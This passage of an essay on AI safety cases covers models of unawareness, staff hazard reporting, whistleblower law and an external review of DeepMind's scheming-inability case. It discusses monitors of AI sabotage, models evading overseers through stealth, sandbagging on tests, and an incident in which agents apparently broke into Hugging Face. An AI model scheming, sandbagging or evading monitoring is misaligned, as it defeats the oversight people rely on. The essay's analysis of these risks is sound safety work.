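Dropping necessitation does not help much. The standard model also has the property of monotonicity, which means that anyone who knows an event knows whatever follows from it. Ω follows from every event, so staff who do not know Ω know nothing. Staff who had missed class C would not even know what their own tests had found about doses. Dekel and colleagues then drop both properties and require only that people who are aware of something know some trivial truth about it, such as that a wrong dose is a wrong dose. Even then, a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything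 and knows nothing. This model cannot describe the people who write a real safety case, because they have thought of a good deal and missed something.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using each state as both the analyst's and the agent's description of how things might be. The analyst's descriptions have to specify whether class C causes harm, but the staff's should not include class C at all.

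Fritz and Lederman dispute that the theorem rules out the standard model, because the theorem requires the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that the analyst adds only to represent what somebody considers possible. In their three-state model, the conditions hold in the one state that describes the actual situation, and the agent is unaware of something in that state. Some of the other states violate KU introspection. Such states are hard to picture, but Fritz and Lederman reply that nobody needs to be able to picture them on their own.

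Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, argues against plausibility instead. An event is a set of states, not a sentence, so "the staff do not know that they are unaware of class C" is the same event as "it is raining or it is not", because both are true in every state. A person can know that event by thinking about rain, without having class C in mind. Weakening plausibility to exclude such trivial cases is enough to make unawareness possible again. I think these are good objections to the theorem's title, but they do not refute the diagnosis that a model of the staff has to distinguish what they have in mind from what is true.

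### A separate list of what people have in mind

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed one way to do this in 1988, ten years before the theorem. Halpern and Rêgo describe and extend the idea in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*. The model keeps the standard states but gives each person, in each state, a list of the sentences they are aware of. A person knows a sentence implicitly if it is true in every state they consider possible, and explicitly if it is also on their list.

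Suppose the staff's list holds every sentence they can build from "class A causes harm" and "class B causes harm". The sentences "class A causes harm or it does not" and "class C causes harm or it does not" are both true in every state, but only the first is on the list, so the staff know the first explicitly and the second only implicitly. In the standard model, the two sentences are one event, because they are true in the same states. With a list, the staff can explicitly know one without the other, and the theorem no longer applies.

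Implicit knowledge is an odd notion. Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton claiming that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Implicit knowledge makes more sense as an outsider's record of what would follow from the staff's information.

The analyst also has to decide what goes on the list. In many models, a person counts as aware of a sentence exactly when they are aware of every basic fact in it. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, doubts that this assumption is harmless, since people often fail to connect thoughts they already have. In Class C, for example, the staff may know that the assistant tends to agree with users and that some users have delusions, without ever putting the two together. Under the usual assumption they would count as aware of the combination, so the model would not show that they had missed it.

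### Poorer and richer spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several sets of states, called spaces, instead of one. Each space has its own vocabulary. Every state in a space with a richer vocabulary has a counterpart in each space with a poorer one, and the counterpart leaves out whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot describe.

The assistant's staff work in a poorer space with three states: A, B and "neither". The richer space has four: A, B, C and "no harm". A and B are the same in both spaces, but C and "no harm" in the richer space both correspond to "neither" in the poorer one.

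| Statement | In the staff's space | In the richer space |
|---|---|---|
| Class A causes harm | One state, with a probability of 2% | One state |
| Neither A nor B causes harm | One state, with a probability of 97% | Two states: C and no harm |
| Class C causes harm | They cannot express it | One state |
| Class C does not cause harm | They cannot express it | Three states |
| Nothing causes serious harm | They cannot tell it apart from "neither" | One state |

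The unaware staff read the 97% they gave to "neither" as the probability of no harm, but a reader with the richer vocabulary can see that "neither" also covers class C. Staff who had considered class C and dismissed it would have split the figure into 0% for class C and 97% for no harm, whereas the unaware staff have not split it. When somebody names class C, they have to divide the 97%, and may have to revise their other figures too.

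The theorem does not apply to this model because "not C" now means every state where the vocabulary covers class C and class C does not cause harm, rather than every state outside C. The states in the staff's poorer space belong to neither "C" nor "not C". "The staff do not know that they are unaware of class C" is now true throughout the richer space, but it cannot be expressed in the poorer one. The staff can therefore fail to know it and still know plenty about doses and data. The steps that led to a contradiction now lead only back to the starting assumption that the staff are unaware of class C.

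Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that you don't know it. Holliday objects that this confuses unawareness with overconfidence. Suppose staff are sure that the assistant gives correct doses, but it doesn't. They can't know something false, and because they think they know it, they don't know that they don't. By the definition they are unaware of the question, even though they had doctors grade the answers. Heifetz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people are never certain of anything false, but people who write safety cases sometimes are. Holliday adds that overconfidence about one thing can come from unawareness of another. An investor may be sure that a firm is profitable because a sophisticated kind of fraud has never occurred to them. Similarly, staff may be sure that an assistant is safe because class C has never occurred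 to them.

Models with several spaces can also represent people whose awareness has different gaps. A recurring example in this literature is a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value by $20, and the buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. At a price of $100, both are willing to trade, because the owner thinks a share is worth $100 or $80 and the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120. Similarly, a safety case's author and reviewer can both sign it with confidence while each has missed a possibility the other has thought of.

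### Knowing that something is missing

People often know that they have missed something without knowing what. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient, but can't name them. To express this, they add "there is" and "for all" to the logic, which separates two statements that sound alike:

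the staff know that there is something they are unaware of;

there is something that the staff know they are unaware of.

Only the top statement can be true, at least under the usual assumptions, because the bottom one would require staff to have the particular thing in mind.

Under the standard assumptions, this logic required people to be certain either that they were aware of everything or that they were not, but a careful team is usually unsure. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, solve this problem by giving different states different vocabularies. The staff might consider two states possible, one in which the vocabulary contains only A and B, and another in which it also contains q. They don't know what q means, and swapping it for another label would change nothing that they know or believe.

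Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, call such labels "shadow propositions" and add probabilities. The staff could then put 80% on having thought of everything and 20% on having missed something. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies people who expect to meet new things but cannot say which. One rule in the paper gives the chance that the next item will be of a new kind, after T items of which k were new when they appeared:

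(α × k + θ) / (T + θ).

Here θ reflects how likely novelty seemed at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much past surprises lead a person to expect more. Suppose the support desk's 200 reports fell into 30 kinds, and take θ = 1. With α = 0, the chance that the next report shows a new kind of problem is 1/201, or about 0.5%. With α = 0.5, it is 16/201, or about 8%. Reasonable people could choose either value of α, so the rule makes their expectations consistent but does not determine what they should expect. Both figures are probabilities of seeing some new kind of problem, not of class C in particular, which the staff still cannot name.

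A team can write that it has surely missed something and still claim, without contradiction, that its log contains every hazard that matters. Whatever it missed may be harmless, though the team would need a good reason to believe this. Conversely, the log can be incomplete even if the staff thought of everything, because they may have dismissed a serious hazard and left it off.

The admission is also much easier to make, but it doesn't help anyone decide where to look. Staff can do better if they have partial information. In Halpern and Rêgo's logic, a person who cannot name something can still know that someone else is aware of it, and even that the other person knows it to be true. For example, staff who can say "The support desk knows of a problem that we have not heard about" know whom to ask. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that when people have gathered enough partial information about a thing,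 they invent a name for it. The testers who found the GPT-4o update slightly off may have had some of the information they needed to name the problem.

### What a reviewer can use

In the several-spaces model, checking a safety case in its own terms cannot reveal this kind of gap. Suppose that in one quarter the assistant confirms a user's delusion and the user stops taking medication, while in another quarter nothing bad happens. Both quarters count as "neither" in the staff's space, so every statement the staff can make in their vocabulary is either true of both or false of both. A reviewer who checks only those statements, however carefully, cannot tell the quarters apart. To do that, the reviewer needs a distinction that the staff did not make.

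The models do not supply that distinction. Class C is in the richer space because the analyst put it there, and an analyst who had not thought of class C would have included only the poorer space. The staff cannot use the model to examine their own awareness either. Schipper points out that, in the sale of the firm, showing the buyer the full model would make the buyer aware of the lawsuit.

People in these models are also either aware of something or not, and they reason perfectly about whatever they are aware of. Real staff forget things, half-notice them and miss obvious conclusions, so a developer should not assume that every omission is unawareness in this strict sense.

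Still, the example suggests that a reviewer might question the staff about "neither", the part of their description that they have examined least and to which they assign 97% of the probability. Even a reviewer who has never heard of class C can ask them to describe the worst quarter that they would still count as "neither". If somebody answers with a user who talks to the assistant every night and stops seeing friends, the staff have found a state that their space could not describe.

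## Getting staff to raise hazards

When a reviewer asks staff to describe the worst quarter they would still count as harmless, someone present must be able to answer. The support worker who has read the relatives' letters knows about class C (confirming users' false beliefs), but may not realise the letters matter to a safety case, may be afraid to raise them, or may have raised them once and heard nothing back. Each of these problems needs its own remedy, and the people who approve the release may not notice that staff aren't raising the hazard.

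### Why silence tells an unaware approver nothing

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that people will end up disclosing what they know even when it is bad. Suppose a product lead knows how many wrong doses the assistant gives per 1,000 medical answers. As far as the release manager knows, the number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The lead can show the true figure or say nothing, but can't fake it, and wants the assistant to look as safe as possible.

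If every lead stayed silent, the manager would assume each had the average result, which is 3. A lead with a 1 or a 2 would therefore do better by disclosing it. The remaining leads would have a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a lead with a 3 would disclose too. That would leave 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so a lead with a 4 would also disclose. Only a lead with a 5 would stay silent, so the manager can treat silence as an admission of the worst result.

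This works because the manager knows that a dose figure exists and notices when it is missing. The outcome is different if the lead also knows how often the assistant confirms a false belief (class C), a hazard the manager has never thought of. If the lead says nothing, the manager's estimate of the total risk stays at 3%, whatever the lead knows. If class C adds between 0.5 and 4 percentage points, mentioning it raises the estimate to between 3.5% and 7%, and the acceptance limit is 5%. Even a lead with the lowest result gains nothing by speaking, so the chain of disclosures never starts.

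Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showed in 2021 that the argument fails in this way whenever the listener may be unaware of something the speaker could report on. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) summarises the result as showing that such a listener can infer nothing from the absence of a message. The lead need not be dishonest. A lead who thinks class C is trivial, or assumes the manager already knows about it, will also say nothing, and the manager will be just as reassured.

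Asking a general question partly solves this problem. If the manager asks every lead, "What have you seen that is not on the hazard log?", the manager can notice a refusal to answer without having thought of class C. A lead who replies "nothing" has made a statement that may later prove false, which matters to anyone who cares about honesty or fears being caught. But the manager still can't tell a lead who is hiding something from one who has seen nothing, so the old argument only partly holds.

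### Who gains by speaking

Francetich and Schipper ask when an informed person has a selfish reason to make someone else aware of a possibility. In their model, a buyer orders goods from a contractor, and only the contractor knows what each unit costs to make. The buyer has overlooked some possible cost levels, and the contractor can point them out before the buyer offers terms.

If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with such costs tells the buyer, because the terms offered would otherwise be too poor to accept. With three cost levels, the two cheaper contractors also want the buyer to know about the most expensive one, since they look better by comparison and earn more. With more than three levels, some cheaper contractors may prefer to say nothing, because a buyer who learns of very high costs may focus on contractors with those costs and stop offering terms that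 suit the cheaper ones. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them, since doing so would make every contractor look expensive.

Something similar probably happens inside a developer. A red team that needs three months for long test conversations, but whose manager has allowed three weeks, will explain why three weeks is too short. A product team that could check for class C in two days has no such incentive to speak up, because finding anything would delay its launch. The analogy is loose, since many safety staff care about more than their own interests, but it suggests that an approver will hear more about hazards that explain a team's existing difficulties than about those that would cause new ones.

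Developers could pay people to report hazards, but somebody would have to decide which reports deserve payment. Francetich and Schipper describe a proposal by Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt in which a neutral arbitrator settles claims about design flaws that nobody listed in advance. The proposal works only if people can verify a flaw afterwards, and studies of real contracts show that the parties often still disagree. With class C, the product team and the support desk could argue for months over whether the assistant had made anyone ill.

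### What research on speaking up has found

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer mistakes. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared six months of medication errors in eight units across two hospitals with nurses' questionnaire ratings of their managers and teamwork. Detected errors per patient day varied about tenfold between units and were higher in the units with better ratings. Another researcher, who did not know the error counts or the ratings, then visited the units and found that people in the high-error units talked about mistakes more openly. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors, rather than more likely to make them.

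Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors, so differences between patients or workloads may also have played a part. But the reasoning behind the conclusion is sound:

reported errors = actual errors × share that staff notice × share of those that they report.

Suppose one unit makes 40 errors, notices 80% of them and reports 75% of those, which produces 24 reports. Another makes 60 errors, notices 50% of them and reports 10% of those, which produces three. A director who looked only at the reports would think the second unit eight times safer, even though it makes 50% more errors. An AI developer that receives fewer reports after a reorganisation should check whether staff are noticing fewer problems or reporting fewer of those they notice.

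Other studies have compared staff reports with a separate count of harm. *The Incident Reporting System Does Not Detect Adverse Drug Events* (David Cullen and colleagues, 1995) found that hospital staff had filed reports on only three of 54 patients harmed by drugs. In a much larger study, the inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems caught 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Hospital administrators explained that staff had not seen 61% of all the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. So about seven in ten of the unreported events were missed because staff did not recognise that there was anything to report. A safer or more convenient channel would probably have recovered few of those reports. The support worker who files the relatives' letters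 under "inaccurate information" also does not recognise that there is a hazard to report.

Fear can also keep staff from raising hazards. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 85% of the 40 employees interviewed recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Many worried about seeming like troublemakers or damaging relationships at work. *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. Employees who saw their manager as open to ideas were more likely to offer suggestions, even after the researchers allowed for differences in personality and job satisfaction. Surveys like this can't fully separate cause from effect, since managers may also become more open when their staff bring them good ideas.

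Removing fear may not be enough to make people speak up. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan found that feeling safe was more closely related to not withholding concerns, while believing that one could make a difference was more closely related to speaking up. A support worker who doesn't fear punishment may still not mention the letters if the support desk's last three warnings changed nothing.

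### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

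The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. Analysts read each report, may telephone the reporter for more information, and then remove identifying details. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents are not covered. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, and publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly bulletin.

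The system has collected more than two million reports. Like other voluntary reports, they can show how a problem arises but not how common it is, partly because some kinds of event give pilots a stronger reason to seek protection than others. If reports about an airport rose from 50 to 100, close calls there could have doubled, or an article in a pilots' magazine could have prompted more pilots to report. NASA warns against using the numbers to estimate how often something happens.

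An AI developer could easily copy the immunity but would find the independence harder to copy. A confidential channel run by the product team's managers would resemble the FAA's first attempt. A separate safety office or an outside body has less reason to punish the reporter, but confidentiality is hard to keep in a small company. If only three people have seen the relatives' letters, removing the name from a report will not hide who wrote it. The analyst can still help protect the reporter's identity by combining the report with others or asking the support desk a general question that does not reveal the complaint.

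Confidential channels also become less useful if staff get no replies. After a few unanswered reports, the people with the most to say may stop using the channel, leaving mostly minor complaints. An automatic message of thanks does little to prevent this. In a useful reply, the developer would tell the support worker what it checked, what changed, and why it decided against doing more. The worker could then correct any misunderstanding, such as an analyst treating class C as a problem with factual accuracy.

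How executives reply matters even when staff speak openly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), first published by *The New York Times*, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The executives who received those emails must have known about the monitoring gap. A better reporting channel would have made little difference, but requiring executives to record their reasons and let someone else review them might have helped.

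### Written lists before discussion

When a group meets to discuss hazards, it tends to discuss what most of its members already know, partly because more people can bring it up. If each person who knows of a hazard has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a hazard known to all eight people at a workshop has a 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%, chance of coming up. A hazard known only to the support worker has a 30% chance. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 experiments in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups whose members each held different pieces of the crucial information were eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups in which everyone had all of it.

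If everyone writes a separate list before anyone speaks, the support worker no longer has to interrupt the engineers, which removes part of this disadvantage. Separate lists also help to estimate what a search has missed. The leader could then circulate the combined list and ask for additions. Francetich and Schipper describe a formal version, by Kym Pram and Schipper, in which a mediator pools what the participants' reports reveal, tells everyone, and lets them revise their reports until nobody wants to add anything. In the assistant's case, the entry "relatives complain about all-night conversations" might remind an engineer of an odd pattern in the usage data, and the two employees might then recognise class C, which neither would have recognised from one piece alone.

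The procedure becomes routine when people copy their list from last quarter. The leader can also ruin it by tidying up the wording of entries. If "it agrees with my brother that the neighbours are spying on him" becomes "accuracy, other", the most useful entry of the day is lost. Keeping the original wording beside the tidied version takes little work and lets a later reader see what the support worker meant.

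### Dissenting reports and vetoes

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the dissenting report and vetoes in OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training. Once the safety case is finished, someone other than its authors looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk separately and reports on both. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

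Naming an author makes dissent a duty, so someone with doubts no longer needs the courage to volunteer them. But 卜's Chinese wording could mean that the author is either another member of the same team or a member of another team. This matters because a close colleague has probably worked from the same description of the system. Even an outsider who reads only the safety case will mainly find defeaters in its existing steps. To find class C, the author would need complaints, usage data and some real conversations, preferably before reading the team's argument.

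Assigned dissent may also be weaker than real dissent. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one person truly disagreed with groups in which someone only played that part, and found that groups with a real dissenter came up with more original ideas. A developer could therefore ask who has the most doubts about a run and offer that person the dissenting role, instead of rotating it among staff. If ten dissenting reports in a row have changed nothing, the safety cases may have been excellent, or the reports may have become a formality. A reviewer can get some idea of which by counting how many reports named a hazard that was not on the log.

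Vetoes protect against a different failure, in which someone knows of a danger but is outvoted. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI policy, argues that four separate groups should have to approve a risky deployment and that each should be able to halt work in an emergency. It cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not block it. It also warns that such a rule works if the company means it but is easy to ignore otherwise.

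If three approvers have heard of a serious hazard and each independently has a 50% chance of blocking the run, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. If none of them has heard of the hazard, their vetoes offer no protection against it, and adding a fourth approver who hasn't heard of it wouldn't help. Vetoes can also delay safe work: if each approver wrongly blocks one safe run in 20, about 14% of safe runs will stop. Approvers blamed for these delays may hesitate to use the veto again or defer to whoever seems best informed, so the veto might stop working as a check even though it remains in the rules.

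Other parts of the guidelines could discourage candour. 卜 reports that a newly found problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, must trigger a plan to pause all related training. This is sensible, but a junior engineer with a half-formed worry may hesitate to report something that could stop hundreds of colleagues' work. The company could reduce the pressure by having someone else decide whether the report meets the threshold. The senior leaders responsible for a run are also directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to incidents, and OpenAI considers this in their performance reviews. This gives them a strong reason to prevent incidents, and perhaps also a reason to describe a borderline event as less than an incident.

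### Unease without an argument

Dissenting reports, vetoes and hazard logs all work best for people who can say what is wrong. The testers who found the GPT-4o update slightly off could not yet say what was wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written statement that could include such impressions. The person who decides on a deployment would record any unease, along with what they understand about the safety case, what they do not, and whether each gap matters to the decision.

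A reader's unease about a safety case triggers a search for what is missing. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the reader may have sensed that the case fits together only because its writers left something out. They suggest checking whether the writers excluded awkward facts, played down expert dissent, or narrowed the system boundary until the argument worked. If the unease remains after the search, it becomes a defeater that somebody has to address. If it goes away, the decision-maker records it as resolved.

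A tester of the assistant might write, "It was very nice to me, and I didn't like it." In a directed search, the developer could ask which replies caused the feeling, continue those conversations for another two hours, and show them to a psychiatrist. This would take perhaps two days, which is worthwhile if it leads to class C but too long if testers write something similar about every update. The developer can keep old notes and check after a year whether updates with such notes caused more trouble than those without. With few bad updates, the comparison will be weak, but still better than trusting the most confident tester.

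Barrett and colleagues tried their method by role-playing in an invented robotics company, and did not run the tests they had designed to measure a decision-maker's understanding. So there is no evidence yet that recording unease finds real hazards. They also designed the method for the decision-maker, who may be the last person to notice anything odd. Extending it to testers and support staff seems more promising, as long as managers do not require staff to justify a concern as soon as they raise it. Over time, the process is likely to become a formality, with staff routinely writing "none" in a box marked "any concerns?".

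### How Anthropic relies on staff reports

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a developer can rely on staff reports without knowing how good they are. Staff used the model heavily and reported strange behaviour by clicking a thumbs-down button or posting in internal channels. Anthropic counted this informal monitoring among its safeguards against sabotage by the model. But it admitted that it had put "only modest effort" into checking how reliable the reports were, and was not confident that it would learn of every important category of problem.

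Anthropic had tested its automated supervisor, a model that looks for misbehaviour in coding sessions, much more thoroughly. The supervisor caught between 91% and 100% of the planted misbehaviour in four sets of examples, 275 in all. Anthropic could test its staff in a similar way by having an internal model occasionally behave oddly and counting the reports. If staff reported six of 20 planted oddities, the rate would be 30%, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be between 15% and 50%. Staff would need to know in advance that such exercises take place. As with planted software defects, the result would probably overstate how often staff report real oddities.

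Anthropic notes that staff are especially inclined to report problems in the first few days with a new model. A hazard such as class C, which develops over weeks of conversation, would tend to appear after that inclination had faded. Engineers who mostly use the model to write code may never see it.

Staff also had to approve some of the coding tool's commands before it ran them. This review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic attributes this to how rarely reviewers find anything malicious. The psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the same effect in a laboratory study, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Regular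 planted examples would therefore also help keep reviewers alert.

A report still needs somebody to follow it up. Anthropic was more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for major problems, and less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. These priorities are reasonable for a company with limited staff, but a hazard that nobody understands yet will often look rare and harmless when it is first reported. Anthropic also had not evaluated how well its investigations caught misaligned models.

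### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

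Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that they stayed within the norms of their jobs. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The letter says the company was still developing its policies during that investigation. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and checked with managers. Wang still had access to an executive's email from recruiting work because the IT department had not removed it as requested. Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking to the press.

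Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Companies need rules on confidential material, and safety staff can break them too. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its statement the morning after the researchers posted their letter, so colleagues saw both accounts within a day.

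The effect on hazard reports depends largely on what those colleagues now believe. Korbak and colleagues fear that people no longer know what is allowed, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who can't tell whether talking to METR is part of the job or grounds for dismissal are safest saying less. There is no public evidence yet that OpenAI staff have raised fewer concerns since October. Counting concerns would not settle the question, because a rise could mean more candour or more problems.

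### Whistleblower law

Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-regulation. California had already passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a danger or a breach of the law's safety requirements. These employees may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

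Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the person who used it a monthly update on the investigation, and report disclosures to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. These rules address the problem of unanswered reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

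The protection is narrow, though. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the support worker with the relatives' letters would probably not qualify. Unless the developer has broken SB 53 itself, the employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Class C harms people one at a time, so it would not count. Other California law protects employees who report a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but an assistant that agrees with a deluded user may not be breaking any law or regulation.

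SB 53 would not protect an employee who took a concern only to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is not on the law's list of recipients. A tester who only feels that something is wrong also can't point to a specific danger. That tester's protection depends almost entirely on the developer's own rules, which could promise that nobody will suffer for raising a concern in good faith, even if it is vague or turns out to be wrong.

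## Using outside reviewers to find missing hazards

Employees who name a new hazard may delay a colleague's launch or harm their own careers. Outside reviewers risk less and may not share the assumptions of the people who wrote the safety case, but they know far less about the system. A review of a Google DeepMind safety case, published in April 2026, shows both the advantages and the drawback in unusual detail.

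### What DeepMind claimed

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025. They argued that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They did not try to prove that the model's aims were good. They argued that it lacked the ability to do serious damage even if its aims were bad, and they used two premises:

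to cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness;

Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's argument has two premises, one about Gemini's abilities and one about what severe harm requires, and its conclusion follows if both are true. DeepMind supported the first with tests on stand-in tasks. For the second, it relied on earlier papers and its own threat modelling, which covered sabotage of code, research and decisions.

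The claim that severe harm requires stealth is also a completeness claim, because it covers every route to severe harm, including routes that nobody at DeepMind had listed. A single route that needs little stealth would invalidate the argument, however badly the model did on the tests.

### The review, step by step

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

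Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. These notes contained many of the problems the team later worked out in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI testing and safety engineering had spotted more of them. At the end, the team went back to the notes and found a few significant points it had not developed. One was that a model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Other review teams could easily do the same final check of their notes.

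The reviewers then tried to establish the scope, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use inside DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. If it meant all of Google, a mistake could affect a large part of the world rather than just spoil one team's experiment.

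Next the reviewers mapped the system as 11 components, including the language model, the people who set tasks, the software that gives the model its memory and tools, and the controls on what it may do. DeepMind had treated the system as a language model with people overseeing it from outside, and its tests examined only the language model. But with memory and background information, the model could know things about its surroundings that it did not know in the tests, and overseers might miss a series of small steps even if they would notice one large one. The whole system could therefore have more awareness and stealth than the model alone. This is probably the most damaging point in the review, because it concerns a misaligned model and so falls within even the narrowest reading of DeepMind's claim.

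The reviewers also made their own list of ways the system could cause severe harm, and worked out four in detail. Some led to harm directly, and others weakened the company's safeguards in ways a later model could exploit. Two of the four began with human error or staff relying too heavily on AI, and did not require the model to scheme. DeepMind had described its three kinds of sabotage in prose, without a hazard log of causes and severities or an argument that the three were enough.

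Two reviewers looked for defeaters by each questioning every step in one branch of the argument, then criticising each other's work. The team also tried to weigh the test results using the kind of measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They published no figures because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped, but they found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from several angles. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use.

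Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. In one, they argued that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because it might underperform on purpose. In another, they objected that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. In the third, on human oversight, they came closest to naming a new hazard. An AI system can act faster than an employee and produce more than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once.

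The reviewers concluded that their method had revealed substantive new concerns. Robin Bloomfield helped invent the method, so it would be useful to see whether other teams get similar results with it.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind stated that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, in which DeepMind argued that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

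Two accidents show how people with privileged access can cause damage through ordinary errors that the usual controls fail to stop, without anyone needing to hide anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

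The CrowdStrike incident alone refutes the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot" cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, because its loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold.

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram covers severe harm in general, although much of the text refers to severe harm "via scheming". The reviewers, who had asked about this claim, understood that DeepMind had made it broad on purpose, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. So although DeepMind could reply that its case was about scheming, the CrowdStrike accident is a strong counterexample to the broad claim.

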